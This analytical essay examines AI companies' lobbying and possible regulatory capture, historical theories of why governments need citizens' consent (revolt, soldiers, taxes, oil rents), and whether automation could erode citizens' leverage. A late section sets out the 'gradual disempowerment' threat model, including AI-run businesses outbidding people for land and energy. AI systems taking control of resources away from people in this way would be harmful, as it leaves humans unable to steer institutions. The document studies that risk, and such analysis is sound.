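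The evidence that companies weaken rules is stronger. During the negotiations on the AI Act, companies tried to widen the exemption for open models and raise the computing power threshold for counting a model as advanced. New York's RAISE Act would originally have prohibited the release of high-risk models, but the governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's milder law. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

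These cases fit the pattern of weak or absent regulation that most interviewees feared. They do not show that all companies want the same thing. A developer may sincerely support a rule about catastrophic risks but fight hard against one about copyright.

### What the money buys

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, and each of the three amounts was a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). They add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, gave a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Nvidia does report under a different legal definition from the other two, but that hardly explains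 why the total is higher than the three amounts combined, so the lower figure is safer to use.

Anthropic reported only $50,000 in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its spending has since grown sharply, but only to a level typical of large technology companies. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which cites an analysis by The Verge.

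Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that they therefore cannot show whether a company supported a given clause or got its way. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them. Their combined budgets indicate the industry's interest in the subject but not how hard it pushed in any one direction.

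The amounts in Brussels are larger, partly because they cover the whole digital industry. The campaign groups Lobbycontrol and Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than in 2023. By their count, reported in taz's *Stark steigende Lobbyausgaben*, it employs the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the European Parliament's 720 members. Companies declare their spending in bands, and the groups nearly always used the lowest figure in each band, so the true sum is probably higher.

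Access to policymakers is also uneven. Of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023, 77% were with industry, according to figures that one interviewee gave Wei and colleagues.

### Who writes the details

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards, and a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The members of their AI committee therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of them worked for companies or consultancies.

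This is not surprising, since the work takes years of meetings and a large company can pay its staff to attend. But a count of seats cannot show who won an argument over a particular clause. Only one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be slowing the work on purpose. Companies gain from delay whatever its cause. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready.

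Independent experts drafted a separate code of practice for developers of general-purpose models at the Commission's request and completed it in July 2025. Following the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission gave these developers their own workshops with the drafters. Birhane and colleagues write that the code grew weaker at every stage until its human rights protections were optional, but they make this claim in half a sentence and cite only a commentary by critics of the code.

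OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final version of the code. Meta refused, complaining that it went beyond the AI Act, so at least one large company did not get the code it wanted. The drafts are public, so a researcher could compare each deletion with companies' written requests, which would come much closer to proving their influence than counting workshops.

### Officials with ties to the industry

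The revolving door is easier to document. Cédric O, a former French digital minister known for criticising the technology industry, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent revolving-door cases in their articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and this one in France. In four of the ten, officials still owned a stake in a company while in office.

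The most serious current allegations concern chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Commerce Department officials also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. According to the New York Times, the investigation continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the officials, and the case then went to the Justice Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts both episodes. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it placed Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

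The order of events in the H200 decision hints at improper influence, but the administration also had a policy argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. As with the bank regulators in 2003, a respectable reason and an improper one would have led to the same decision. In this case, however, committees with subpoena powers may soon be able to read the files.

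The US government sometimes overrules AI companies. In June 2026 it used export controls to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a Financial Times report. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst quoted there, complains that even written US policy on AI resembles letters to individual companies more than rules for all of them. Deciding company by company gives each one a reason to lobby for itself and leaves outsiders with no common standard for spotting favouritism.

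### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and external audits. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

Anyone who suspects dilution will see the accord as a way to head off a statute. Interviewees had similarly feared that the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 would set the agenda for later regulation. Such commitments can also help legislators, who may find it easier to require a practice once companies have publicly agreed to it. It is too early to tell which will happen here. The accord would count as a step towards capture if companies cited it as a reason to reject binding audits and Congress then dropped them.

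Amba Kak, who advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on AI under President Biden, attributes soft US policy to lobbying. She told the Financial Times that the industry had resoundingly lost its fight in Congress to stop state regulation, but that very little else had changed and the companies had therefore had a good quarter. She may be right, but Congress often fails to pass laws even on subjects that nobody lobbies about.

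### The campaign against state AI laws

The fight Kak mentioned is over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It is the best-documented case of AI companies trying to change the rules that bind them.

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation into a budget bill, with no federal rules to take its place. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, but lobbying continued (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Investors and executives then put over $100 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025).

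The White House also took up the cause, though none of the following measures was a statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the FTC sought comments on its theory that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

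In Congress, a June 2026 draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits every six months and pay fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

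Then Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. Trahan is now rewriting the bill as a "floor", which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. At the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Congress had not preempted any state AI laws.

### The case for one national rule

The industry mainly argues that differing state laws slow everyone down. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that "50 different state regulatory regimes" would endanger America's lead over its competitors (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there.

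The cost of the patchwork depends on which companies the laws cover. Suppose 20 states each pass a law that costs a company $500,000 to follow, or $10 million in all. That is 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.05% for one that takes in $20 billion. It would ruin a start-up, but start-ups are exempt from laws that apply only above $500 million in revenue. The complaint is therefore stronger against a broad law like Colorado's original act, which also covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about hiring or loans.

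### Does the campaign amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss's standard begins with a falsifiable definition of the public interest. One candidate is that the largest developers should face duties at least as strong as those in the best existing state law, unless Congress replaces them with equivalent ones. An opponent could refute this by showing that the duties cost more than the harm they prevent. Nobody seems to have done that calculation, so it is still unclear whether this part of the standard is met for the recent bills. It is easier to meet for the 2025 ban, which would have removed state protection without replacing it.

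The next part requires a shift in policy towards the industry, and the case for it is the weakest. The Senate vote was nearly unanimous, and the executive order could not repeal state laws. The exception is Colorado, where the legislature replaced a strict law with a weaker one while companies and the federal government were attacking the original.

The industry's intention is beyond doubt, because the advertising campaign stated its aim openly, but its effect is much harder to show. Trump and Sacks had their own reasons to want light regulation, including competition with China. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis voiced reservations about the original act on the day he signed it, and the state rewrote it before any court had ruled on the lawsuits. xAI's influence may have been decisive, or the state may have corrected a law that its own governor doubted. On the present evidence, the companies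 and their allies have tried to capture the rules and have mostly failed, with one possible success in Colorado.

Companies reply that they are asking for regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for working with the government, but Reuters reported that by September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Wei and colleagues are wary of such statements because many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

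Congress could test whether AI companies want uniform rules or weak ones by offering a single national rule as strict as the strictest state law. A company that objected only to the patchwork of state laws should accept it. Opposition to Trahan's new version wouldn't reveal which a company wants, because a federal floor leaves the patchwork in place and a company could oppose it for either reason.

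## Why have governments needed their citizens' consent?

A company that wants a weaker law has to win over legislators who answer to voters. For most of history, though, rulers answered to hardly anyone outside a small elite, and the elites who later let ordinary people vote gave up power by doing so. Social scientists have proposed four main reasons for this: fear of revolt and the need for soldiers, taxes and educated workers. The last three depend on people's ability to refuse something the government needs, while revolt depends on their ability to take by force what the government will not give.

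### When revolt pays

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites create democracy when citizens can threaten serious disorder, repression would cost too much, and nobody believes promises of reform. Their simplest model compares what the poor have now with what they would have after a revolt.

Suppose average income is ȳ. The elite is a fraction δ of the population and receives a share θ of all income. The remaining 1 − δ people are poor and divide the rest equally, so each of them gets

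(1 − θ)ȳ / (1 − δ)

A revolt destroys a share μ of the country's output. The poor divide what is left and the elite gets nothing, so each poor person gets

(1 − μ)ȳ / (1 − δ)

Revolt pays if the second amount is larger than the first. Both contain ȳ / (1 − δ), which cancels out and leaves 1 − μ > 1 − θ, or

θ > μ

The poor therefore gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income exceeds the share of output that the revolt destroys.

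Suppose θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.4, the elite is 10% of the population, and average income is $10,000. A poor person has $4,444 before the revolt and $6,667 after it, so she is 50% better off even though the country has lost 40% of its output. If the revolt destroyed 70% of output, she would have $3,333 and be worse off than if she had not revolted.

The elite would lose everything in a revolt, so it would rather pay to prevent one. If collecting taxes cost nothing, a 40% tax on all incomes, shared out equally, would raise each poor person's income to $6,667 and reduce each elite member's from $60,000 to $40,000.

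The condition θ > μ shows when the poor would gain from revolution as a group, but not whether any of them would join in. Olson's free-rider problem applies here too, and those who take part may be shot. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea*, criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for setting the free-rider problem aside and inferring what a group will do from what would benefit it.

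The theory covers the problem of getting people to join a rebellion before simplifying it away. Rebels can reserve the spoils for those who help them. In Vietnam, the communist-led Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the party would have preferred collective farms. Rebels can also persuade people that taking part is worthwhile in itself, so even this theory of material interests leaves room for ideas.

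### Why a promise was not enough

An elite facing a revolt may have reason to extend the vote rather than just tax itself, because the poor know that it can cut the tax back to zero once the unrest passes. A bad harvest, a war or a depression may help people to organise for a few months, but most such movements soon break up.

Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten. The elite raises their income to $6,667 in that year and lets it fall back to $4,444 in the other nine. Over the long run, the poor average $4,667 a year, compared with $6,667 every year after a revolt. Even if the elite shared all income equally in the year of the threat, the poor would average only $5,000, so they would do better to revolt while they can.

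Giving the poor the vote is more convincing than a promise because it lets them, as the majority, keep the tax in place after the threat of protest has faded. It gives them an explicit and lasting check on the elite. An elite could still try to take the vote back, but it would then face political parties that the new voters had formed.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) points out that, by this argument, the poor have less need of the vote if they can threaten revolt nearly every year. The elite then has to keep paying them, so the poor can believe its promises. This may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state. Well-organised workers may thus get money instead of power, but they can count on the money only while they stay organised.

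British history fits the theory reasonably well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first reform, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), fell in England and Wales from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. The wider vote was not the only cause, since a growing number of skilled workers also reduced inequality and the First World War raised taxes.

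After the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, democratic reforms followed in neighbouring Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Rulers there may have feared revolution, but reformers may also have been inspired by what they read about Paris. Either would have produced reforms at the same time, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

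Citizens who gain the vote do not always keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) argues that democracy gives the rich a reason to stage a coup because it redistributes income. Very unequal countries may swing between democracy and dictatorship, as Argentina did for most of the twentieth century.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers

Fear of revolt was probably not the main force behind modern democracy, according to *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted. It notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not much more likely to be democracies. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. This evidence about guns is only weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because the threats in their theory also include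 strikes, demonstrations and riots, which don't require guns.

Von Knebel gives more weight to armies. A ruler who asks people to risk their lives has to offer something in return, and soldiers may doubt that he will still honour a promise after the war. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that giving people the vote made the promise believable. Rulers' need for soldiers depended partly on technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precision weapons later made them less useful.

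Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars. But wars also bankrupt and topple governments, so the timing does not prove that rulers granted the vote in exchange for military service. A government that can force men to serve may not need their consent, and some states did raise mass armies without such an exchange. Russia, for example, introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906.

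Wars also cost money, and citizens could demand representation in return for higher taxes. Their bargaining power depended on how easily they could avoid paying. Merchants, who could hide their profits or move them abroad, had more of it than farmers, whose fields tax collectors could see. Representation won this way goes first to people with something to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson cite an account in which the seventeenth-century English Parliament served as a commitment to low taxes, which helped property owners long before the poor could vote.

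Von Knebel also reviews another link between wealth and democracy, proposed by the political scientist Carles Boix. If the rich can move their capital abroad, voters cannot tax it very heavily, so the rich have less to fear from democracy. Land and oil wells cannot be moved, so their owners have more to fear. An oil-rich government may resist democracy because it does not need its citizens' taxes, or because those who control the oil have so much to lose.

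The argument about educated workers has the least support. By the late nineteenth century, factory owners in Britain and the United States needed better-educated workers, which may have given those workers more bargaining power. But as von Knebel acknowledges, the benefits of schooling take decades to appear and are spread widely, so no single factory owner had much reason to push for it. His evidence is that US states can attract high-wage employers by investing in education, which gives a state a reason to want schools but doesn't explain why it would let the pupils' parents vote.

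### Governments that live on oil

If governments share power because they need taxes, governments with another source of income should share less power. The best available test is rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) linked oil wealth to authoritarian rule in a study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross tested three explanations: oil-rich governments can keep citizens quiet with low taxes and patronage, they can afford stronger security forces to suppress them, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually favour democracy. He found at least limited support for all three, but only the first is about governments no longer needing their citizens' money.

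However, comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differed in many ways before either produced oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that an effect could not have been visible in most of those years. Nobody produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person a year. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry, most often between 1973 and 1976, or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

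Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data, allowing oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980, and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only countries producing over $500 of oil per person count as producers. The difference persisted when Andersen and Ross compared countries with their own past.

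This is close to an ideal test. Oil alone made little difference, but it began to matter once governments received the money. Around the same time, however, dictatorships were falling in other regions, across Latin America in the 1980s and in eastern Europe from 1989, but largely not in the oil states of the Middle East. Comparing a country with its own past controls for lasting differences between countries, but not for a new difference between regions like this one.

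Later studies that follow changes in oil supply mostly point the same way:

- *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* finds that countries' democracy scores were flat before their oil production peaked and rose afterwards.
- *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that after the peak of discoveries, the level of democracy was on average 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Gabon, which had a period of political reform, was an exception.
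- *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024) finds that large oil and gas discoveries cut an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30–50%.

The last result may have little to do with taxes. In the study's model, rulers and their opponents spend on weapons, so the result fits an account in which oil pays for repression. A dictator who stays in power longer also hasn't necessarily prevented democracy, since another dictator might otherwise have taken over.

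The link between oil and lasting autocracy also has exceptions, and there are doubts about the data behind it. According to work by Thad Dunning, described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil*, Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. One possible reason is that oil money can pay for public services, so the rich have less reason to fear voters. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* summarises an argument that the data are biased because oil may have helped some small Arabian monarchies survive as separate states. Their survival adds oil-rich autocracies to the count even if oil did not make any country more autocratic. By this account, the link disappears once the bias is corrected.

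### Norway had voters first

Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not harm. All adult men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913, more than half a century before its first large oil field was discovered in 1969. The oil money went to a government that voters could dismiss and that had to explain its plans to parliament.

This is good evidence that oil need not destroy an established democracy. It is weaker evidence about a government that can do without its citizens, because Norway never became a true rentier state. It puts much of its oil income into a fund, spends only a limited part each year and still taxes wages. Norwegian voters in effect chose to keep the state dependent on them, a choice the subjects of an oil monarchy never had.

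Whether oil or democracy came first does not fully explain whether a country stays democratic either. Venezuela already had a large oil industry when it became a democracy in 1958, and it lost its democracy after 1999. In Guyana, democracy has weakened since ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits offshore in 2015. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, warn against blaming oil for much older political tensions. They think electoral reform and parties' commitment to democratic norms may matter more than expert management of the revenue.

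Strong parties, courts and civil society may explain why some oil-rich countries remain democratic. But the strength of these institutions partly depends on how much the government needs its citizens. For example, a trade union whose members are all out of work has little money and cannot threaten a strike, however good its rules are.

### Elites against elites, and the force of ideas

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels offer a different account of democracy's origins. They argue that newly rich merchants and industrialists feared the landowners who controlled the state more than they feared the poor, and wanted a parliament that could stop the government from seizing their property. Growing income inequality could then favour democracy, because it might mean that a new commercial class was getting rich, but unequal landownership would hinder democracy.

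*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a mathematical model in which elites adopt elections as a better way to share power among themselves, even though citizens cannot threaten to rebel and nobody redistributes income. Elections might therefore survive even if ordinary people lost all their leverage, but that would be limited comfort, because those elections would exist to settle disputes between elites.

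Competition within an elite can also help outsiders. One faction may extend the vote because it hopes the new voters will support it, as some historians argue happened in Britain in 1867. A faction can have this motive even if it doesn't need the new voters' labour or taxes.

Women's suffrage is the clearest case where ideas mattered, because fear of an armed uprising explains it poorly. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between elites contributed to democratisation, especially for women. Acemoglu still rejects the view that societies simply become wiser in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024). He argues that democracy usually arrives in the middle of intense conflict, and that growing wisdom cannot explain why it arrived in some countries and not others. This is a good objection to treating ideas as the only cause, but people need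 some idea of what they are owed before they will fight for it.

### Which explanations rest on dependence

Von Knebel names three factors that created democracies and three that helped them last. These factors depend to different degrees on a government's need for its people.

| Factor | How it may favour democracy | Does it rely on needing citizens? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with more equality | The rich lose less to redistribution | No |
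| Security | Rulers need soldiers and war taxes, and fear revolt | Yes, except for fear of revolt |
| Educated workforce | Employers need skilled people | Yes |
| Economic performance | Democracies may grow and innovate more | Partly, through workers and inventors |
| Success in war | Loyal troops, better weapons, more careful choice of wars | Partly, through the troops |
| Better decisions | Open debate brings problems to light | For information, not labour |

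The evidence for the last three is mixed. Von Knebel cites an estimate that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. But studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, and their good record in war may come from avoiding wars they expect to lose. He warns that small samples and confounding factors make it hard to generalise.

His method adds to the uncertainty. He says he reviewed the literature but does not explain how he searched for studies or weighed them against one another. He also leaves out revolutions and influences such as democratic neighbours and earlier experience of political pluralism, partly because policy can do little about them, though they may have been important causes.

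Von Knebel concludes that large-scale automation threatens democracy by weakening several of these supports at once. This follows only if democracy still needs the conditions that produced it. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives a reason to doubt that it does, since the poor wanted the vote because it would outlast their threat of revolution. But the vote has to survive attempts to take it back, and according to one study that von Knebel cites, only a fifth of democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid a complete breakdown. Economic development makes a slide less likely to begin, but it offers no protection once one is under way.

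## Would automation remove citizens' leverage over the state?

Von Knebel's warning concerns democracies. The thesis of gradual disempowerment is broader, since it covers the economy and culture as well as the state, and Kulveit and colleagues argue for it in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they run on people's work and thought.
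3. If they come to need less of that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies lobby for laws that make them richer.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

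The third step needs the most support. Workers who lose their jobs to automation can still vote, so it isn't obvious that they would lose their deliberate influence along with the influence their work gives them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a government faces consequences for ignoring its citizens, and that these become less serious once it no longer needs their taxes or cooperation. This explains why a government could ignore its citizens more easily, but it doesn't show that it would.

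The last step can take two forms, relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live as well as before or better but have less and less say. They might live on dividends and benefits in a country with little crime and regular elections, while ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Citizens could lose their leverage over the state in either case, but relative disempowerment requires much less to go wrong.

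Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens would then rely on the government for nearly everything while it no longer needed money from them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about incentives. Governments fund schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies offer good salaries because they need good staff. If AI does the work, neither kind of spending brings a return. Drago and Laine compare AI to oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine because AI takes enormous capital to develop, few companies and governments control it, and they can profit from it without most of the population. Laine's main concern in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, is that society has less reason to look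 after people in general if factories and data centres matter more and workers less. Inequality between people is a secondary concern.

These incentives leave rulers some choice. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were ruled by long-serving autocrats. But by 2010 Oman had cut child mortality to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109.

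### What a strike can stop

Strikes can lose their force long before employers automate every job, because an employer only needs a substitute that keeps the business running for longer than the strikers can go without pay.

Suppose a company's support staff do work worth $100,000 a day. If software can cover $20,000 of it, a strike costs the company $80,000 a day. A few years later the software can cover $90,000, so a strike costs only $10,000 a day and the staff have lost seven-eighths of their leverage. The company may still keep all its staff because of contracts, regulations or a few difficult customers, in which case the employment figures won't show the loss.

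Employment figures are therefore a late indicator, and so far they look fairly normal. Unemployment across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 5.0% in September 2026, just above the record low of 4.8% in 2023, according to TNOnline's *OCDE* (2026). In the United States it fell to 4.1% in October. Youth unemployment in the OECD rose to 11.5%, its highest level of the year. But young people were more likely to be unemployed than older people long before AI, and these figures don't separate AI's effect from other causes.

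Studies that compare occupations are better at isolating the effect of AI. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption to the US labour market as a whole in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study narrower groups, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The two findings are compatible, since beginners in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Employers may have stopped hiring beginners, which would weaken the next generation of workers before it affected current ones.

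The share of income that goes to workers has changed slowly. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, cite a fall of about five percentage points in labour's share of global corporate income between 1975 and 2012, and put the usual pace of decline at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. This differs somewhat from the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but their figure covers only the United States and a much longer period.

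Workers still have most of their power to strike, especially in manual work such as nursing, building and repairs. Partial automation can even give the remaining workers more leverage. If only five technicians know how to keep a port's cranes running, they can stop as much cargo as hundreds of dockers once could. But five people are easier to buy off than hundreds, and they may not ask for anything that the rest of the town wants.

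### The staff of AI companies

Some of the strongest labour leverage today belongs to the people who build AI. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but it risked losing nearly all the company's staff if it didn't reinstate him.

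That leverage served the staff's own wishes, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale. Google's employees used their leverage for a more public cause in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a petition against helping the US military analyse drone footage and some resigned. Google let the contract expire. The company resisted more in 2024, when it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

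More recently, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, withdrew a $25 million political donation, and in 2026 AI company employees wrote a letter on pacing AI development. Both are weaker evidence of leverage than the events of 2023. Brockman may have withdrawn the donation because he worried about his staff, but he also had customers and the press to consider. A letter puts little pressure on a company unless the company believes the signers will stop work or leave if it ignores them.

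These employees have leverage because few people can do what they do. That may change, since the AI agents they build are getting better at research. If AI systems do most of the research, a walkout like the one threatened in 2023 would worry a board much less. So staff who want to influence how companies build AI probably have more power now than they will later.

### Where governments get their money

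A government could stop needing workers' taxes only if income moved from wages to profits and it could tax those profits. About half of all tax in rich countries now comes from work. The European Commission (2026) puts labour's share of EU tax revenue in 2024 at 51.5%, including social contributions, compared with 21.6% from capital and 26.8% from consumption. People also pay much of the consumption tax out of their wages.

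The averages in the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) are similar. In 2023, social contributions made up 25.5% of tax revenue, personal income tax 23.7% and corporate income tax only 11.9%. Some personal income tax falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. In a breakdown for 29 countries, the OECD (2025) found that taxes on employees' pay supplied 60–80% of personal income tax revenue in 15 countries, more than 80% in nine and less than 60% in five.

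The United States relies on individuals even more. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that individual income and payroll taxes brought in $2,831 billion of the $3,320 billion the federal government collected between October 2025 and April 2026, or 85%. Some of this was tax on investment income, but corporate income tax supplied only 6% of the total. According to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), corporate tax receipts in the first nine months of the fiscal year were 24% lower than a year earlier, while individual income and payroll taxes rose. Whatever its effect on profits, AI has not yet made the federal government less dependent on taxes from individuals.

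Other governments have also collected more tax from workers. The OECD (2025) reports that revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024 as governments raised effective tax rates on labour. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) describes labour income as the main source of funding for social protection in most countries, and warns that ageing populations and labour-replacing technology both threaten this source.

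Ireland is an exception because it relies so heavily on corporation tax. Receipts have grown almost fivefold since 2015 and reached nearly €33 billion in 2025, out of total tax revenue of €137 billion, according to The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). That is 24%, about twice the OECD average. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when ordinary countries' revenues start to resemble those of resource states, such as Norway, which gets about 30% from oil. Ireland's corporation tax share is not far below that, and the country still holds free elections. But income tax and social insurance contributions brought in about €55 billion, so the Irish state could not fund itself without its workers. Much of the corporation tax comes from a few foreign multinationals, which gives those companies some of the leverage that taxpayers usually have.

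### What automation does to a budget

Bastani and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to calculate what would happen if income moved from wages to capital. Their model divides the economy into a private sector and tax-funded services such as health care and education, and treats AI as an increase in the share of tasks that machines can do. They fitted it to EU data for 2023, when taxes took 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income.

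In their main scenario, machines take over another five percentage points of private-sector tasks and 2.5 points of public-service tasks. Each newly automated task at first costs 20% less. If nothing else in the budget changes as a share of the economy, the change in the deficit is

(1 + τ_c) Δs_E − (τ_L − τ_K) Δs_L

Here s_E is spending on public services and s_L is labour income, both as shares of value added (roughly, national income). Δ means "the change in", and τ_c, τ_L and τ_K are the tax rates on consumption, labour and capital.

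Labour's share falls by about 4.5 points. The government loses 0.174 points of revenue for each point that moves from labour to capital, which is the gap between the two tax rates, so the total loss is 0.79% of value added. Public services become slightly more expensive because they need many workers and wages rise. The lost revenue and higher costs together raise the deficit by 0.87% of value added, even though the economy grows by 12%.

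This result depends on the government expanding services as people get richer and want more of them. If it kept services as they were, the deficit would instead fall by 1.54% of value added. Services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3% people would want. The fiscal effect of automation therefore depends largely on how much of the growth the government chooses to spend on schools and hospitals.

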